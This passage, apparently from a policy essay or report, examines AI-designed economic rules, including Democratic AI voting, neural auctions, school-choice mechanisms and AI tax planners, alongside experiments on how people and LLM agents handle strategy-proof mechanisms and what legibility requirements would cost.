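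Koster and colleagues call Democratic AI a research method, reject "AI government" and want elected representatives, rather than such a vote, to decide what to adopt. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, accept that training on votes provides "only a limited version of democracy" and that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent and interpretable. If representatives decide, they or their advisers need to understand the rule well enough to judge it, so it must still be legible, though to far fewer people.

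### When the majority gains at others' expense

A majority may also consent to a rule that harms everyone else. Suppose a new rule pays three players one coin more each and the fourth eight coins less, so that the group loses five coins overall. If all four vote according to their own payouts, the rule gets 75 per cent of the votes, a larger share than the AI's rule won against any rival.

Rich players in the experiment had some protection because the majority needed their coins, not because they could vote. Koster and colleagues trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this system's rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Overall, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the original rule. People who are too ill to work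 cannot bargain by withholding contributions, and they are also the most likely to fall below a threshold for contributions.

The voting procedure can give a minority some influence. In the first experiment, a player who disagreed with the other three still had a 25 per cent chance of getting the rule they wanted. Balaguer and colleagues instead used a majority vote, so three players could always overrule the fourth.

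Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the score, much as the law protects them. Their network treated all four seats alike, so it could not learn to pay player 2 less just for being player 2. But it could still treat people differently according to how many coins they had or gave. To prevent that kind of unfairness, somebody has to decide in advance which differences in treatment are unacceptable, without relying only on the majority's votes.

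## Do people act well under rules they do not understand?

A strategy-proof mechanism works as intended only if participants see that honesty is their best choice, or at least act as if they do. Economists have measured how often people fail to do this in laboratories and in real admissions systems. Newer experiments test whether an AI adviser or agent can make up for participants' lack of understanding.

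### Bidding in the laboratory

In a real auction, only the bidder knows what the object is worth to them, so nobody else can tell whether a bid is honest. In 1987 the economist John Kagel and his co-authors avoided this problem by auctioning an imaginary prize. They told each bidder the prize's dollar value to that bidder, and paid the winner that value minus the price. A bidder with a value of $40 who won at $30 received $10.

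Some people played 30 second-price auctions, and others played 30 ascending auctions. If everyone bid honestly, the price in either format would equal the second-highest value. Li reports that it did so in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 per cent of the second-price auctions. Prices in the second-price auctions were still far from the second-highest value after 30 rounds.

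That experiment compared only two groups of bidders in each format. In 2015 Li repeated the comparison with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of one format and then ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder also had to cover a random mark-up of up to $3. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value.

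| Auction | Rounds | Second-price | Ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With random mark-up | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With random mark-up | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large. If everyone had bid honestly, the winner of a standard auction would have made a profit of only about $4.

Li found a similar difference in a much simpler task. The students shared out four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 each, in an order set by lottery. They either took turns picking a prize or submitted ranked lists, which a computer used to pick for them in the same order. Everyone could see what the prizes were worth, so an honest list only required ranking four sums of money, yet 29 per cent of the lists contained errors. In 36 per cent of games with lists, the outcome differed from the one honest lists would have produced, compared with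 7 per cent of games in which people took turns.

Li later ran the task with 404 people who played only once, for prizes 12 times as large. The figures were 40 per cent and 8 per cent, and people who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average. Their most common mistake was to swap the two best prizes, perhaps because they expected someone else to take the best one.

### What helps people choose well

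Li's explanation is that ascending auctions and taking turns are obviously strategy-proof. But people in an ascending auction, unlike those in a sealed-bid one, also watch the price climb and may see their rivals drop out.

Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, also economists, separated these features. In one of their formats, people submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock count up through the prices as each bidder dropped out automatically at their own bid. Nobody could act while the clock ran, so the decision was the same as in an ordinary second-price auction, and Li's theory predicts no improvement. Yet the clock removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid and ascending formats, according to *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026). Letting people bid live, which makes the best choice obvious in Li's sense, removed another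 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals drop out also helped, as Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) note in *Engineering Simplicity*.

Bidders saw the passive clock only after they had bid, so it could have helped them only in later rounds. A family that applies for a school place once has no later rounds, so Li's one-shot experiment, in which taking turns made a large difference, is the better guide for such people.

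An obviously strategy-proof mechanism can also fail to help at all. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, asked 160 people, in pairs, to divide 20 units of a good, such as hours of tutoring between two teaching assistants. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the further they ended up from it. If both asked for more than 10 hours, or both asked for fewer, the rule gave them 10 each. If one asked for 17 and the other for 5, the second got 5 and the first got the remaining 15. Under this rule, the best strategy is to ask for your true ideal amount.

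When people reported their ideal amounts, about half of the pairs reached the intended division. In the obviously strategy-proof version, the division started at 10 hours each and moved one hour at a time until somebody stopped it. People chose correctly more often at each step, but they had to make several choices in a row, and one mistake could spoil the result. This version did no better overall than asking people for their ideal amounts.

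A third version did much better. It kept the simple reports but showed people their partner's current report while they were deciding. It also showed them every result they could get given that report, so they could pick the best one from the screen without understanding the rule. Brown and colleagues note that school systems in Wake County, North Carolina, and in Inner Mongolia have given applicants similar feedback.

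### Mistakes in real admissions

People also make these mistakes when their careers are at stake. The American residency match prominently advises applicants to rank hospitals in their true order of preference. In one survey that Li cites, 17 per cent of applicants said they had not. In an experiment by other researchers, medical students who had just been through the match played a game for money that used the same procedure, and 23 per cent submitted a false list. The survey depends on what people admit and the experiment was a game, but the two figures are fairly close.

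The clearest mistakes come from admissions to psychology degrees in Israel and undergraduate degrees in Hungary. Applicants could rank the same course twice, with and without a scholarship. Some ranked the unfunded place first, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. They may have feared that asking for money would hurt their chances. The mistake made no difference to applicants who would not have won the scholarship, but those who qualified for both places lost the scholarship.

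Some apparent mistakes might be deliberate. People may rank a popular school lower to avoid the disappointment of rejection, but *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?* concludes that this is only a minor cause. Misplaced confidence may matter more. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* describes an experiment by Meisner, Süer and colleagues in which people ranked schools under a strategy-proof rule. Additional information and biased beliefs about their own priority both changed the lists they submitted, although neither should have.

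People can also rank schools honestly without knowing why they should. *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* points out that an honest list may be the default. Somebody who ranks honestly out of habit will do well under deferred acceptance but may do badly under immediate acceptance. The share of honest lists therefore probably overstates the share of people who understand the mechanism.

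### What to tell participants

If people do not see that honesty pays, the obvious remedy is to explain the mechanism to them. The experiment in which people learned deferred acceptance without learning that honesty is best also tested other explanations. Gonczarowski and colleagues recruited 255 Americans online and 287 students at Cornell University. Each person competed with three computerised players for four prizes of known cash value. After reading a description and completing some training, they played ten rounds for money and then answered 18 questions about whether honesty pays. One asked whether they might sometimes earn more by ranking their most valuable prize second or lower. (They could not.)

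All the participants played under deferred acceptance, but they received one of five descriptions:

- **Almost nothing:** the process takes everyone's rankings and priorities into account.
- **Usual procedure:** the full steps of deferred acceptance, with practice in carrying them out.
- **Full menu procedure:** how to calculate a player's menu from the other players' rankings, after which the player gets the prize on it that they ranked highest.
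- **Textbook definition:** whatever ranking a player submits, no other ranking would have won them a prize that stands higher on it.
- **Short menu description:** the same two steps as the full menu procedure, without the calculation.

None of the descriptions told people how to rank the prizes.

| Description | Questions answered correctly | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
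| Usual procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Full menu procedure | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Short menu description | 71% | 59% |

Guessing on true-or-false questions would give a score of about 50 per cent, so people who had learned the usual procedure probably knew little more about honesty than people who guessed. The full menu procedure contained the same argument for honesty as the short description, but people who also had to learn the calculation scored 13 points lower, which suggests that the extra detail distracted them from the part they needed.

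Choices were better only among people who understood the rules well. Those who scored below about 75 per cent on understanding ranked the prizes honestly around half the time, whether their score was low or middling. Most of those who scored above 80 per cent ranked them honestly in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds. The short menu description moved more people into this top group than any other description, but its effect on average behaviour was small. Part of the link between understanding and honesty may exist because attentive people do well at both.

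These results bear on what the law should make operators disclose. A duty to publish the full procedure would help experts trace outcomes, but there is little reason to expect it to help participants act well. To help participants, a law could require operators to provide a short statement of what a participant's own report can and cannot change, and to test the wording on ordinary people first. Someone would also have to check that the statement is true.

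Operators could also tell people what to do. In a laboratory experiment, Hermstrüwer (2025, *Procedural Information as a "Game Changer" in School Choice*) found that telling people their best strategy, with or without the rules, made them rank schools more honestly under deferred acceptance. An earlier version, *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (2019), reports that such information did not make people more likely to play the best strategies under immediate acceptance. Anyone can follow the advice to rank schools honestly, but under immediate acceptance the best list depends on what other families do, so no instruction that simple would be right for everyone.

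### Publishing the odds

In 2016 Amsterdam adopted a lottery for secondary schools that was strategy-proof, meaning that families could not gain by misreporting their preferences, but many children ended up at schools low on their lists. A reform in 2019 guaranteed places but gave up strategy-proofness. When word spread that families could now gain by misreporting, the school boards stopped publishing the lowest lottery number that had been enough for a place at each school, which parents had used to estimate their chances.

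Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues tested whether publishing the odds would encourage misreporting in *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*. In 2025 they gave 140 parents in the city's admissions process a hypothetical task with a similar rule. The parents were asked to imagine that they preferred school A, then B, then C. They could submit that list or replace one or two of their lower choices with very popular schools they did not want. Because the rule is designed to place children in schools near the top of their lists, a child whose lower choices are hard to get into has a better chance of getting the first choice, but also a greater risk of getting no place.

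Each parent chose three times, first without odds, then with realistic odds, and finally with odds that gave the boldest list a 90 per cent chance of the first choice.

| Information | Honest list | One false choice | Two false choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No odds | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Realistic odds | 57% | 38% | 4% |
| Favourable odds | 40% | 21% | 39% |

Tasnim and colleagues conclude that publishing the odds could discourage harmful misreporting by showing parents the risks. Their figures give this limited support. With realistic odds, the share of parents who misreported rose from 20 to 43 per cent, and only about two fewer parents chose the boldest list. But even with a 90 per cent chance of success, about 60 per cent of parents did not choose the boldest list. The parents saw the three scenarios in the same order, so some may have changed their answers simply because the researchers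 asked again. Most had a university degree, and none had a real school place at stake.

The parents who misreported may have served their own children well. Under a rule that rewards false lists, better information helps a family pursue its own interests, sometimes in ways that hurt another family. Withholding the odds does not fix this, because families with good contacts still learn how to game the rule. A city that wants to publish its admissions data without encouraging misreporting therefore has a strong reason to choose a strategy-proof rule, although some families may still misread the data.

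### Reacting to complicated taxes

A tax schedule tests a different ability, because taxpayers need to know what they would keep to decide how much to work. In an experiment reported in *Complex Tax Incentives* (2015), Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger paid people for each unit of work and taxed their earnings. Some faced a simple tax system and others a complicated one, but the most profitable amount of work was the same under both.

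The researchers then introduced the same series of new taxes in both systems. People under the complicated system adjusted their effort too little, and some ignored the new taxes. They were as likely to ignore large changes as small ones. People with lower cognitive ability underreacted more.

A government that wants its taxes to disturb people's work as little as possible might welcome this lack of reaction. But the people who failed to react earned less than they could have, and those who found it hardest to work out what to do lost the most. Complexity also makes AI-designed taxes harder to evaluate. The simulated workers in the AI Economist learn through long training how to respond to each policy. If real workers overlook half of a complicated schedule, its effects could be quite different from those in the simulation.

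### Advice from a chatbot

People who do not understand a rule could ask an AI system what to do. Its advice could be cheap and available to everyone, and the system could analyze rules that no parent would have time to read.

People follow a chatbot's advice whether it is good or bad. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

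In another experiment, described in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic, but donations were about the same in all three groups. People may rely on their own values when deciding how much to give, whereas choosing a fund has a right answer that they may not know. Ranking schools under deferred acceptance is more like choosing a fund, because the family knows what it wants but may not know how to get it.

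*Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* proposes an experiment that would test this directly. Only some participants in a school assignment game get a chatbot, and in some cases honesty is not the best strategy. Those cases matter because a chatbot that always recommends honesty would look competent under deferred acceptance, where honesty is the best strategy.

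The fund experiment also suggests that it matters who runs the adviser. If a school district or an auction house provided the chatbot, participants would again be relying on the operator's word, as medical students once did in the residency match. Disclosing the conflict of interest may not be enough to protect them. An independent adviser could check whether false reports ever benefit the people who make them, but only if the operator publishes the rule.

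### Agents that bid and rank

A participant could also let an AI agent submit the report. Under deferred acceptance, such agents behave much more as the theory predicts than people do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which applied for five places with full knowledge of everyone's preferences. In most settings, close to 100 per cent of their lists were honest, compared with 45 to 55 per cent of people's lists in an earlier experiment that used the same instructions. Under immediate acceptance, where a false list can get an applicant a better place, the agents often submitted one.

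The agents were less reliable under a strategy-proof rule called top trading cycles, in which students can in effect trade their priorities at different schools. Gemini's lists were mostly honest only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT's agents were less honest when the instructions described jobs and companies instead of students and schools, although the task was otherwise identical.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that AI bidders struggle with broadly the same auction formats as people. Zhu and colleagues ran second-price and ascending auctions with three AI bidders, who each valued the item at between $0 and $49. The older models they tested bid too little in the second-price auctions, whereas people tend to bid too much. Google's Gemma 3 bid an average of $5.30 below its value in the second-price auctions, but only 30 cents below in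 the ascending ones.

Many of the older models' explanations followed the logic of a first-price auction, in which bidding below one's value makes sense. GPT-4o seems to have applied this habit whatever the payment rule. It planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of first-price auctions, 68 per cent of second-price auctions and 60 per cent of third-price auctions.

Some short explanations helped. Telling the older models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut their average error from $3.20 to $1.95. But none of the 600 explanations they then gave for their bids repeated that point. When a prompt told the models to think about the worst case, they mentioned it far more often but bid no better. A client therefore cannot judge an agent by how well it explains its bid.

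More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, erred by an average of only 3 cents under the standard description. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rule as a menu, telling each bidder that the other bids set a "price to win". GPT-5 still bid honestly, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect honesty to an average error of $8.70. In many cases it mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the best bid for that format. In the experiment on deferred acceptance, a menu description had helped people more than any other description, so wording that is good for people may not be good for their agents. An operator whose participants include both would have to test its descriptions on both.

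In all these experiments, the researchers told the agents what to want. A real agent has to learn this from its client. If a parent has not decided whether a short journey matters more than good exam results, an agent that ranks schools honestly may still submit the wrong list.

### Unequal agents and shared mistakes

AI agents could also create a new divide between people who can afford good ones and people who cannot. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) calls delegation to AI agents "a genuinely novel source of inequality". In simulated consumer negotiations, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. The difference is small for one purchase but could add up for somebody who uses the weaker agent for everything.

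The choice of provider can affect how buyers and sellers split the gains from a deal, even when both sides use the same model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain with copies of themselves over supply contracts. On average, the buyer got 70 per cent of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's Gemini and 40 per cent with OpenAI's models. If most firms in a market used the same provider, deals could favour buyers or sellers without anyone having chosen that.

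*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, which are giving everyone a basic agent and matching agents only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce inequality by helping users against powerful online platforms. It is therefore still uncertain whether agents increase or reduce inequality.

The choice of mechanism could reduce the advantage of having a better agent. In bargaining, a better agent can take more of the gains from a weaker one, but in a strategy-proof mechanism, a free agent that reports its client's true preferences submits as good a report as the most expensive agent. The expensive agent might still help its client learn more about the schools, but it could not gain by outwitting the free one. The spread of AI agents is therefore a reason to value strategy-proofness more, even if the agents understand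 complicated rules perfectly.

Equal access would not prevent shared mistakes. When different people misjudge an auction, some bid too high and others too low, but clients of the same model may all make the same mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, about 40 per cent of the older models' explanations exactly duplicated others that the same model had written for the same value and instructions.

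Suppose three bidders value an object at $45, $36 and $15, and an agent mistakes a second-price auction for a first-price one. In a first-price auction of this kind, the standard formula for three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. If only the first bidder uses the agent, it bids $30 and loses to the second bidder. Bidding the full $45 would have won the object for $36, a gain of $9. If all three use the agent, they bid $30, $24 and $10. The first bidder wins and pays $24 instead of $36, so the mistake costs the seller $12 and the bidders nothing.

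In school assignment, correct advice can become wrong when many families receive it. Under immediate acceptance, a family that asks a model for a safe second choice might get the name of a school that usually has places left after the first round. If hundreds of families get the same answer, the school will fill up in the second round and some of them will miss out. Under deferred acceptance, the advice to rank schools honestly remains correct however many families receive it.

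## What do complex rules gain, and what would a legibility requirement cost?

People bid and rank better under simple rules, but a simple rule may raise less money or do less for equality. Requiring legibility means accepting any such loss. Researchers have measured the loss most carefully for auctions, where revenue is easy to compare.

### Selling two items to one buyer

In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out the most profitable way to sell a single item. Doing the same for several items is much harder, because the seller can offer bundles and discounts as well as separate prices.

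Suppose a seller has two items and one possible buyer. The buyer's value for each item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, the two values are independent, and the buyer values the pair at the sum of the two. The seller knows all this but not the actual values.

The seller could set a separate price p for each item. The buyer buys an item with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected revenue from it is p(1 − p). This is largest at a price of $0.50, which brings in an expected $0.25 per item, or $0.500 in total.

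The seller could also offer both items together or nothing. For prices up to $1, the chance that the two values add up to less than p is p²/2, so the seller expects

p(1 − p²/2).

The best price for the bundle is √(2/3), or about $0.816. The buyer accepts two-thirds of the time, so the seller earns $0.544 on average. Bundling helps because a low value for one item often comes with a higher value for the other, which makes the total easier to predict.

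The best possible menu offers either item alone for about $0.667, or both for about $0.862. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) gives the menu's revenue as $0.549. Replacing separate prices with a bundle therefore raises revenue by almost 9 per cent, but replacing the bundle with the best menu adds less than 1 per cent.

### How a neural auction learns

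As of mid-2026, nobody had a general formula for the most profitable strategy-proof auction of several items to several bidders. Researchers look for good ones by training neural networks. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, which consists of two networks. The first takes in all the bids and sets each bidder's chance of getting each item, scaling the chances so that they never add up to more than 1 for any item. The second picks a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the value they reported for their expected winnings. Honest bidders therefore never pay more than their expected winnings are worth to them.

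Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer draws imaginary bidders from a known distribution of values.
2. It runs the auction with honest bids and records the revenue.
3. For each bidder, it searches for the false bid that would gain the most, improving its guess 25 times.
4. It adjusts the networks' weights slightly to raise revenue and reduce what bidders can gain by lying.

In the earlier notation, the regret of a bidder with true preferences t, when the others report s, is the largest value over all false reports r of

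u(t, o(r, s)) − u(t, o(t, s)),

or zero if no false report helps. Let R be the average revenue and gᵢ the average regret of bidder i. Training tries to make the following as small as possible:

−R + Σλᵢgᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σgᵢ)².

Here λᵢ and ρ set the size of the penalty for regret. From time to time, the computer increases each λᵢ by ρ times the remaining regret, so the penalty for persistent regret grows. Revenue dominates the score early in training, and the penalty matters more later.

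For two bidders and three items, training took about nine hours. The older method of solving for a complete table took 69 hours, even with each value rounded to one of five levels.

### What neural auctions earn

With one buyer and two items, RegretNet earned $0.554, slightly more than the best strategy-proof menu can, but only because a little regret remained. With two bidders and two items, it earned $0.878, compared with $0.862 for the best auction from earlier computer searches. Both RegretNet figures assume that everyone bids honestly, although some bidders could gain a little by lying.

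*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) removed the remaining regret by having the network generate menus. For each bidder, the network takes only the other bidders' bids as input and produces a list of options, typically 300, each with a price. Some options are lotteries for an item. Software then picks the best option for the bidder, given their bid. Every strategy-proof auction can be described as a set of menus, so using menus does not in itself reduce the revenue an auction can raise.

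Two bidders may pick the same item. Training penalises such clashes, and a second program then raises prices until none can occur. This program checks a grid of possible bids and leaves a safety margin for bids between the grid points.

The table compares GemNet's average revenue with that of the best separate auctions, again with values between $0 and $1.

| Bidders | Items | Separate auctions | GemNet | Gain |
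|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $0.833 | $0.878 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | $2.083 | $2.310 | 11% |
| 3 | 3 | $1.592 | $1.675 | 5% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.657 | $3.124 | 18% |

The seller could run each separate auction as an ascending auction starting at $0.50, which bidders would find easy to play. The last column therefore roughly estimates what insisting on simplicity would cost the seller.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 18 per cent figure. RegretNet usually earns slightly more than GemNet because it tolerates some regret, but in this case it earned only $2.651. Dütting and colleagues also note that separate auctions approach the best possible revenue as the number of bidders grows. This suggests that a third bidder would reduce the gain on five items, but the reported gain rises from 11 to 18 per cent.

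Jiang and colleagues calculated ceilings on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction. For two items, the ceiling is 1.8 per cent above GemNet's revenue with two bidders and 3.7 per cent above it with three. With two bidders and two items, a strategy-proof auction, however complex, could therefore earn only about 7 per cent more than separate auctions. RegretNet's reported revenue is sometimes above the ceiling, so part of its apparent gain comes from assuming that bidders will bid honestly even when they have a reason not to.

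These comparisons also assume that the seller knows how likely each value is. A real seller has to estimate this, and a poor estimate could wipe out a gain of a few per cent. But in a large sale, a few per cent can be a lot of money. If a more complex rule had raised 5 per cent more in the American spectrum auction, wireless companies would have paid almost $1 billion extra.

### A tax formula and its rival

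Designers of taxes usually care about equality as well as money. A standard benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra dollar, at any given income, as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

G is the weight that society gives to an extra dollar for people above that income, with the average across everyone set at 1. α describes how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The last term, e, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0.4 and α is 2, the rate is 50 per cent when e is 0.3 and 33 per cent when e is 0.6. A legislator who dislikes the result can say which of the three numbers seems wrong.

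The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption in its simulated economy of gatherers and builders. At the start of each of ten tax years, the AI planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets in steps of five percentage points, which gives it about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The government then shares the revenue equally among the workers.

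The simulated workers and the planner learn at the same time, so high taxes early in training could teach the workers that working is never worthwhile. The researchers therefore phased in labour costs and taxes. Before the planner began to learn, they exposed the workers to random tax rates so that the workers could respond sensibly to many tax schedules.

In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner set almost the same taxes as the formula. In the full economy, the planner did better than the formula, even though the researchers used the value of e that gave the formula its best results.

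| Simulated workers | Gain in welfare, weighted towards the poor | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The gains came partly from effects the formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the gatherers earned less. But in one version with ten workers, the planner's lead over a schedule based on US federal income tax was not statistically significant.

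### Taxes that nobody can explain

In the economy with four workers, the AI planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and its lowest on the brackets either side of them. Zheng and colleagues say that no intuitive explanation of its schedules is possible, and that a tax's simplicity seems to trade off against the welfare it produces. A taxpayer could still calculate a bill from the seven rates, but a legislator could not explain why the rates were right, which Saez's formula would allow.

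It could also be hard to persuade voters to accept the rates. Tacchetti and colleagues describe them as above 50 per cent at every income and as high as 80 per cent for lower earners. This does not fit the four-worker schedule, which had low rates in several brackets, but the planner produced different schedules for different simulated worlds. High rates on low earners are less harsh than they sound when everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. If two people earn $10 and $90 and both pay 60 per cent, each gets $30 back, and they end with $34 and $66.

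High earners learned to exploit the schedules by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on the first $100 and 20 per cent on anything above that. Somebody who earns $100 in each of two years pays $120 in total, while somebody who earns $200 in one year and nothing in the next pays $80. The simulated workers did not do this under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income.

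An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested the taxes on people. In each of two rounds, more than 50 Americans played in groups of four for real money. The researchers had to remove trading because people found every version of the trading screen too hard to use. The AI's tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than all the alternatives on welfare weighted towards the poor. Some players trapped others in corners or blocked their way to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal".

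The people in this experiment faced a fixed tax schedule, whereas the planner in the simulations could change its rates every year. When the researchers tested the fixed schedule on simulated workers, they described it only as competitive with Saez's formula. Much of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from changing the rates, which would also make the tax harder for real people to learn. If so, requiring a schedule stable enough for people to plan around would give up much of the gain.

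Newer systems try to make simulated workers more realistic or to learn from fewer trials. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for workers with different personalities, such as entrepreneurs who dislike redistribution. The model starts from the current US federal brackets, so its proposals at least have a familiar form. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model as the planner, and reports more equality without much loss of productivity. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* infers people's skills and preferences from their behaviour, then predicts how they will react to a new rule. It outperformed earlier learning methods in tests that included tax design. None of this settles how real taxpayers would respond, and the experiment with people suggests that they may do things no simulation has included.

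### When simplicity rules out the goal

A simple auction rule loses a percentage of revenue, but requiring simplicity in school assignment can make the district's goal impossible. Districts often want a stable assignment, in which no student prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted somebody with lower priority. In a 2018 paper that Li cites, Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that unless the schools' priorities take a special form, no rule that always produces a stable assignment is obviously strategy-proof for applicants.

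Three students are enough to show the problem. As in the earlier example, school A's priority order is 1, 2, 3 and school B's is 2, 3, 1. Let school C's be 3, 1, 2. Student 1 ranks the schools B, C, A. Suppose student 2 ranks them C, B, A and student 3 ranks them B, C, A. Under deferred acceptance, B rejects student 1 in favour of student 3. Student 1 then applies to C and displaces student 2. Student 2 applies to B and displaces student 3. Student 3 applies to C and displaces student 1, who ends up at A, their last choice.

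If student 2 had ranked A first and student 3 had ranked B first, student 1 could have got C by ranking it first. The worst result of ranking honestly is therefore worse than the best result of ranking dishonestly, so deferred acceptance fails Li's test.

Asking the students questions one at a time does not solve this. The district can safely ask student 1 whether A is their favourite, because A would admit student 1 whatever the others did. It can ask the other two the same about the schools where they have top priority. But all three may say no, and then any question that helps the district learn more about their rankings brings the problem back.

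The problem disappears if every school uses the same priority order, such as a single citywide lottery. Students can then choose in that order, which is easy for them and gives a stable result. But the district would have to stop giving priority to siblings and to children who live nearby. Whether the simpler rule is worth that loss depends on how much families value those priorities, which can't be measured by revenue.

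Simple forms can be limiting in auctions too. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) examines a type of network that turns each bid into a score and gives the item to the bidder with the highest score. Scores never fall when bids rise, which guarantees strategy-proofness but also means that a higher bid from one person can never lower the price for another.

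A seller can sometimes earn more by charging one bidder less when another bids more. Suppose Ben's bid is always close to zero but reveals what the item is worth to Ana. It is worth $100 to her if he bids nothing and $50 if he bids one cent. If both cases are equally likely, a seller who adjusts Ana's price to Ben's bid earns $75 on average. The scoring network cannot charge Ana less when Ben bids more, so a seller using it earns only about $50.

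### Rules written as code

Readable code lies somewhere between the extremes of a neural network and a simple formula. Liu and colleagues report that the auctions their language model wrote performed competitively with earlier approaches. The model also rediscovered some known designs, including Myerson's auction in special cases and an auction with a minimum price.

Part of the cost comes from repairing proposals that break a condition. Suppose the model writes a rule under which a bidder wins with a bid between $40 and $50 or above $60, but loses with a bid between $50 and $60. Somebody who values the item at $55 would have a reason to bid $45. The repair raises the price to $60, so bidders no longer gain by misstating their value, but the seller loses every sale to bidders who value the item at less than $60. The search counts this lost revenue when it scores the repaired rule, so it tends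 to favour proposals that need little repair.

A language model can also use a neural auction's bids and results to write a short program that imitates the auction. The program may help an economist see what the network is doing, although it can be wrong about some cases. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) examines the inside of a trained network directly. Designers can also limit what the network can do, as the Democratic AI team did by giving its planner no memory.

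Readable code directly benefits bidders only if somebody can translate it into a short description. That is easy when the search rediscovers an auction with a minimum price, but it may be impossible when the program has dozens of conditions, even if each line is clear to an expert. A requirement that participants know how to act would therefore have to limit the form of the rule or the menu they see, in addition to making the code readable.

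### Who gets the gain

Participants lose nothing from a legibility requirement if the seller would have kept all the gain from complexity. The two-item example shows how this can happen. The table adds the buyer's average gain, which is the value of what they buy minus the price.

| Offer | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each item for $0.50 | $0.500 | $0.250 |
| Both items for $0.816 | $0.544 | $0.274 |
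| Either item for $0.667, or both for $0.862 | $0.549 | $0.255 |

Both the buyer and the seller do better with the bundle than with separate prices. Compared with the bundle, the menu that earns the most revenue gives the seller another half a cent but costs the buyer about two cents. A search that scores only revenue would still choose that menu. If the seller is a government, the public may get the money back through lower taxes or better services, but a private company's customers don't get it back this way.

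In the simulated economy, the planner's score included equality, and the gains went mostly to poorer workers. The most skilled worker transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the alternative taxes. But whoever controls such a system can change what the score includes. Zheng and colleagues warn that somebody could use a more realistic version to increase inequality and use the AI's results to avoid responsibility.

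A seller can also profit directly from people's confusion. In laboratory second-price auctions, people tend to bid too much. Suppose two bidders value an item at $40 and $30. If both bid their true values, the first wins, pays $30 and gains $10. If both bid $8 too much, the first wins, pays $38 and gains $2, and the seller receives $8 more. Li mentions the general argument that sellers can profit from confusion, which comes from a 2024 paper by Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak.

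Whether an AI search would find such rules depends on how its simulated participants behave. RegretNet assumes that everyone bids honestly, so it cannot detect that people overbid. A search that used realistic imitations of human bidders, as the Democratic AI team did for players of its game, would predict behaviour better. If its only goal was revenue, it would also find rules that lead people to overpay, even if nobody had asked it to. Designers could prevent this by counting participants' gains in the score, or by allowing only rules under which ordinary people can see what to do.

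## Who can tell when the rules have not been followed?

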